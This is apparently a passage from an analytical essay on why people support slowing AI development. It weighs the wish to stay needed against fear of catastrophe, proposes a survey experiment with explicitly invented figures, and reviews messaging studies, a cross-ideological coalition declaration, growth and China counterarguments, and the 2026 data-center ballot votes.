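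Newer work still doesn't separate the wish to stay relevant from other worries about AI. Before the experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), participants rated whether AI is an opportunity or a risk to human society, how predictable its consequences are, and whether it needs regulation. Someone who dreads being unnecessary and someone who fears a catastrophe could give the same answers to all three.

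### An experiment that could settle it

Many people want priests and nannies to stay human, so the wish to stay relevant probably raises some people's support for a slowdown, but nobody has measured by how much.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether the wish to stay relevant raises support for a slowdown. Researchers would show each participant one of four descriptions of the year 2045, chosen at random. In two, long and independent testing has shown that AI is safe. In the other two, experts think there is a serious chance that it will cause a disaster. Within each pair, society still depends on what people do in one description, while in the other AI does nearly everything and nobody needs people to do it. Every description guarantees the participant the same comfortable income. Participants would then say whether AI development today should go faster, continue at its current pace,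 slow down, pause or stop.

Suppose the following shares wanted AI to slow down, pause or stop. All the figures are invented.

| | People still needed (%) | People not needed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI is safe | 30 | 42 |
| AI is dangerous | 68 | 72 |

The top row answers the question. Both groups in it read that AI was safe and that they would be well off, so the difference between them shows what being unnecessary adds:

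42 − 30 = 12 points

When AI is dangerous, being unnecessary adds 72 − 68 = 4 points to support for a slowdown. When AI is safe, it adds 12, so the average is 8. Danger adds 38 points if people are still needed and 30 if they aren't, or 34 on average. With these numbers, fear of harm would matter about four times as much as the wish to stay relevant, but both would raise support.

Being unnecessary raises support for a slowdown by eight points less when AI is dangerous than when it is safe, perhaps because most people who would object to being unnecessary already want a slowdown for safety. An ordinary poll can't show this overlap. It would find a large majority for slowing down and few people who wanted it only to stay needed, and the wish to stay relevant would become visible only after AI had become safe.

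The sample would have to be fairly large. With 500 people in each group, the 12-point difference would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so the researchers could be confident that it wasn't zero. The 8-point overlap compares two differences, so its margin would be larger, about 8 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 1,340 people per group, or nearly 5,400 in all.

A larger sample wouldn't help if participants still thought that the safe world without human workers sounded dangerous. The researchers should therefore ask how likely a disaster seems in the world they described. Suppose that the perceived chance was 20% in the safe world that still needs people and 28% in the safe world that doesn't. Suppose also that it was 70% in the dangerous world that still needs people. Going from 20% to 70% raised support for a slowdown by 38 points, or about 0.76 points for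 each point of perceived danger. The extra eight points of danger would then account for

8 × 0.76 ≈ 6 points

of the 12, and relevance would account for the other 6 at most. This assumes that each extra point of perceived danger has the same effect, which may not be true.

Researchers should also check whether participants noticed the difference in how much society needs people. A question from Hou and colleagues could help. One of its answers is that AI may be a useful tool but "human experts will still be needed". The opposing answer is that AI will replace experts and put them out of a job, so a researcher who wanted to avoid raising the issue of income would have to remove the mention of job loss.

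An AI that can do everything also sounds more useful than one that still needs human help. Participants might imagine it curing more diseases and want it sooner, which would hide some of their wish to stay needed. Every description should therefore promise the same cures and prosperity. The choice of outcome measure also matters. In the experiments with the fictional office assistant, Pauketat and colleagues measured support for bans with a scale that included a ban on AI-enhanced humans, which a person could support without having any view on the pace of AI.

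"Not needed" could also mean several things. If the 12 points are real, researchers could repeat the experiment with a separate version for each kind of loss. Ron Theusch, the truck driver from Minnesota, might read that self-driving trucks are safe and that he will keep his full pay for life. In one version, nobody would need him to drive. In the others, his neighbors would think less of him, the law would no longer reserve any trucks for human drivers, or a machine would decide which towns the trucks serve. If only the last version made people like him want a slowdown, a vote on the routes might satisfy them more than being able to drive again.

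## Whether appeals to human replacement persuade people and move policy

Campaigners need to know which warnings will get people to act, even if they don't know exactly why people want AI to slow down. Few experiments have tested this, and none seems to have tested a message about obsolescence itself. The closest ones compare warnings about extinction with warnings about more familiar harms, including lost jobs.

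### Warnings about jobs and warnings about extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners should talk less about catastrophe and more about harms people can picture in their own lives. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, a group that campaigns on AI risk and later endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. In October 2025 he and his colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans from online panels, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk, which includes human extinction.

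Each participant answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked first, children second, weapons in the middle, and existential risk last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

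The ranking can't show that any of the messages worked. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores balance out across the 18 messages whether all of them moved people or none did. The study had no comparison group that saw no message, and nobody had to sign anything. Each theme's score also depends on only three messages. Without one unpopular message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real, the mental-health theme would have scored about zero instead of well below it.

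None of the six themes was obsolescence, although people in Seismic's focus groups often talked about respect and about being replaceable. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that worry about jobs is partly about dignity. One of their reasons is that Americans were worried about work when unemployment was only 4.2%. But people can fear losing their wages in five years even if nearly everyone has a job today. The jobs messages may have done well because people want to be needed or because they have rent to pay.

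People in the focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely saw the risk to their own as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is a problem for campaigns about replacement, because people who think this way are more likely to take a course than to sign a petition.

Critics often say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about catastrophic risks. Others read about AI's present harms, read about its benefits, or read nothing.

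In the first and third experiments, the catastrophe headlines raised participants' belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline and the larger third experiment found no drop. Hoes and Gilardi counted job losses as a present harm and had no category for obsolescence. Job losses stayed among the top concerns whatever people had read.

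So campaigners can probably warn about both extinction and jobs without the first warning undermining the second. But the quarter-point effect was measured just after participants finished reading, and it may not last a month. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether participants would sign a petition for responsible AI development, though their article reports only how people judged the risks.

A longer event may change minds more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard, after which the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew least about the subject moved most. But the audience was far from typical. The typical American in Coleman and colleagues' study put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%. The Harvard study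 also had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may be inclined to agree.

### What unions, churches and AI safety groups can agree on

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 groups warnings about jobs, children, relationships and loss of control under one heading, the replacement of humans.

The endorsers listed with the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American union federation, and a professional association of audiobook narrators. They also include AI safety groups such as ControlAI and Pause AI, and religious leaders such as Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who both signed the earlier statement on superintelligence, are listed too, as are the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader.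 The names on the list are more informative than its length, because some organizations appear twice and one is listed only as "Self".

Warning about replacement suits such a coalition because its members can use the same words to object to different losses. A union official can mean the loss of jobs and wages, an evangelical pastor can mean that no machine should take the place of a parent or minister, and an AI safety researcher can mean that humans would lose control. They don't have to accept each other's reasons or agree on whether extinction is likely. The idea also appeals to voters in both parties. In the institute's poll, 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters chose the vision in which AI serves people without replacing them.

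The agreement may not last once lawmakers start drafting a law. One endorser, the Project Liberty Institute, strongly supported a vision of AI that empowers people "rather than replacing or diminishing them", but said some provisions on liability and competition needed more work. Lawmakers would have to decide who pays for harm and which jobs to protect. An actors' union might insist on limits on digital actors, while a group worried about extinction might be happy to trade them for a ban on superintelligence.

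AI safety advocates disagree about whether to join a broad movement. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the commentator Anton Leicht worries that a popular movement would drop existential risk in favor of causes that draw crowds, such as data-center moratoriums. Alex McCoy of Humans First, which endorsed the Declaration, replies that Congress will deal with AI regardless and will ignore groups that stay out of politics. Both could be right, since a bigger coalition might pass more laws that do less to address extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's results don't settle the disagreement because they show what readers worry about, not whether negotiators would drop existential risk, as Leicht fears.

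McCoy's side can point out that the narrower message has drawn few protesters. A March 2026 protest against the AI race, outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, drew a couple of hundred people at most. By then Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by investors and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million to support the industry and claimed a total of $140 million.

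### The case against slowing down

People who oppose a slowdown argue that it would have victims too. Suppose AI raised growth in income per person from 2% to 3% a year. After 20 years, incomes would be higher than without AI by a factor of

(1.03 / 1.02)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 1.22

or 22%. If the faster growth began five years later, the gain would be about 16%. These growth rates are invented, but even modest delays become expensive when growth compounds. A government would also find it easier to guarantee displaced workers a good income in a richer country.

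The medical argument is more urgent, because a woman with a currently incurable cancer may not have five years to wait. Matthew Barnett calculated that a delay could lead to many deaths if AI turns out to be good at medicine. Supporters of a slowdown can answer that researchers could keep using existing AI to search for cures while developers hold back more powerful systems. How much that would reduce the deaths from a delay depends on whether the best treatments need AI that doesn't exist yet.

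Replacing a person with a machine can also benefit the people the machine serves. An AI doctor also doesn't replace anyone if it works in a village that has no doctor.

Competition with China is the hardest objection to answer for anyone who wants to slow AI so that people are still needed. If the United States slowed down alone, American workers might still lose their jobs to Chinese machines, or to foreign companies that used them. The country would then have lost money and influence without keeping anybody useful. The objection is weaker for work that has to happen locally, such as nursing, where a country could require human staff whatever its rivals did.

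President Trump has repeatedly argued that competition with China is a reason not to slow AI development. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed. Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He accepted that there could be guardrails, but said unnamed "negative forces" were warning of things that wouldn't happen. Two weeks later, after a summit with Xi Jinping, he said the country "is not going to be putting on brakes" and compared the fears about AI to hoaxes (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

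Some of Trump's allies resist a slowdown partly because they regard the AI companies' warnings as self-serving, Garekar (2026) notes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. David Sacks, a White House adviser, pointed out that Amodei and the other executives set the pace and could agree not to build superintelligence. That is a fair challenge to the executives, but it doesn't help workers who have no say in what the companies build.

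The China argument is strongest if China would not slow down too. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his concerns about AI, thinks a mutual slowdown should be easy to arrange because people in both countries face the same dangers. Trump has said he would rather not work with China on AI while the United States leads.

Trump's remarks were mostly aimed at people who fear a catastrophe. He mocked the idea that "everybody's going to be dead", which doesn't address the concern of people who expect to live comfortably but no longer be needed. A lead over China wouldn't make them needed again. But some people may take enough pride in their country's position to care less about their own, so the wish for status can also be a reason to want faster AI.

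### How much AI matters to voters

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but far fewer consider it one of their most important voting issues. In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults in October 2026, 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). By comparison, 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. Two weeks earlier, 64% had told the same pollster that AI was developing too fast. If the two samples are comparable, at least 29% of adults hold that view but don't count AI among their most important issues.

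Even 35% overstates how many people put AI first, because respondents could name several issues. The five percentages add up to 337, so the average respondent named more than three of the five. When The Argument's poll allowed only two issues, 6% of voters named AI. In the AP's election-day poll, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, which leaves about three in ten for all other issues, including AI (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026).

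Data centers seem to matter to more voters than these rankings suggest. Gallup found in October that 30% of registered voters rated data-center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. EconoTimes reports that 47% said the same of Iran, one of the three issues that topped Gallup's list.

Polls may count some concern about replacement as concern about the economy, since a voter who expects AI to take her job could reasonably name either AI or the economy. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people see AI as one of several pressures that make life less secure. But a candidate who knows only that voters care about the economy may offer a tax cut, which wouldn't address their concern about replacement.

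Trippenbach and colleagues warn that lobbyists and officials have more influence over an issue when the public ranks it low. Congress fits this pattern. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 86% of adults supported independent safety standards for AI even if the standards slowed development. That month, House Speaker Mike Johnson called for "some guardrails" and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for a slower pace, but Superville and Tang found that neither offered concrete steps. Earlier attempts to pass even narrow rules had failed.

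### The data-center votes of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, local voters in 10 states considered 41 measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026) and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Elsewhere, voters banned data centers or stopped planned ones (Mahoney, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026). In all, 77% of voters sided against the industry.

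More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, so many of the votes took place where opponents had already organized. That may not have changed the result much. In Quinnipiac's national poll, 72% opposed an AI data center in their community and 21% supported one, which is also 77% against if people who gave no opinion are excluded.

These votes are weak evidence that people want to stay relevant, because most of the complaints about data centers could also be made about a chemical plant. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centers. Campaigners also objected to water depletion and air pollution, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds land use and local control. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across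 the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that several Democrats in Texas won after campaigning against data centers, and that an organizer there said rural voters resented paying for them while schools closed. The state's tax break for data centers may cost $3.3 billion.

The demand for local control comes closest to a relevance preference. Mahoney writes that Black environmental campaigners have long wanted a real say in whether polluting facilities are built near them, as well as protection from the pollution. But they want residents to have power over companies, not humans to have power over machines, and a town with complete control over its land could still let AI run its schools.

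Some voters may still have been thinking about replacement. Data centers are one of the few parts of the AI industry that people can vote on, and someone who dreads being replaced might talk about electricity bills because that argument persuades their neighbors. Concern about jobs may also partly explain why the AI Policy Institute found less opposition to data centers that came with guardrails, since the guardrails included retraining for workers.

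California's legislature came closer to voting on replacement itself in 2023 and 2024, when it passed bills that would have required a trained human operator in heavy self-driving trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. The Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, backed the bills to protect both safety and jobs, so legislators could have supported them for either reason.
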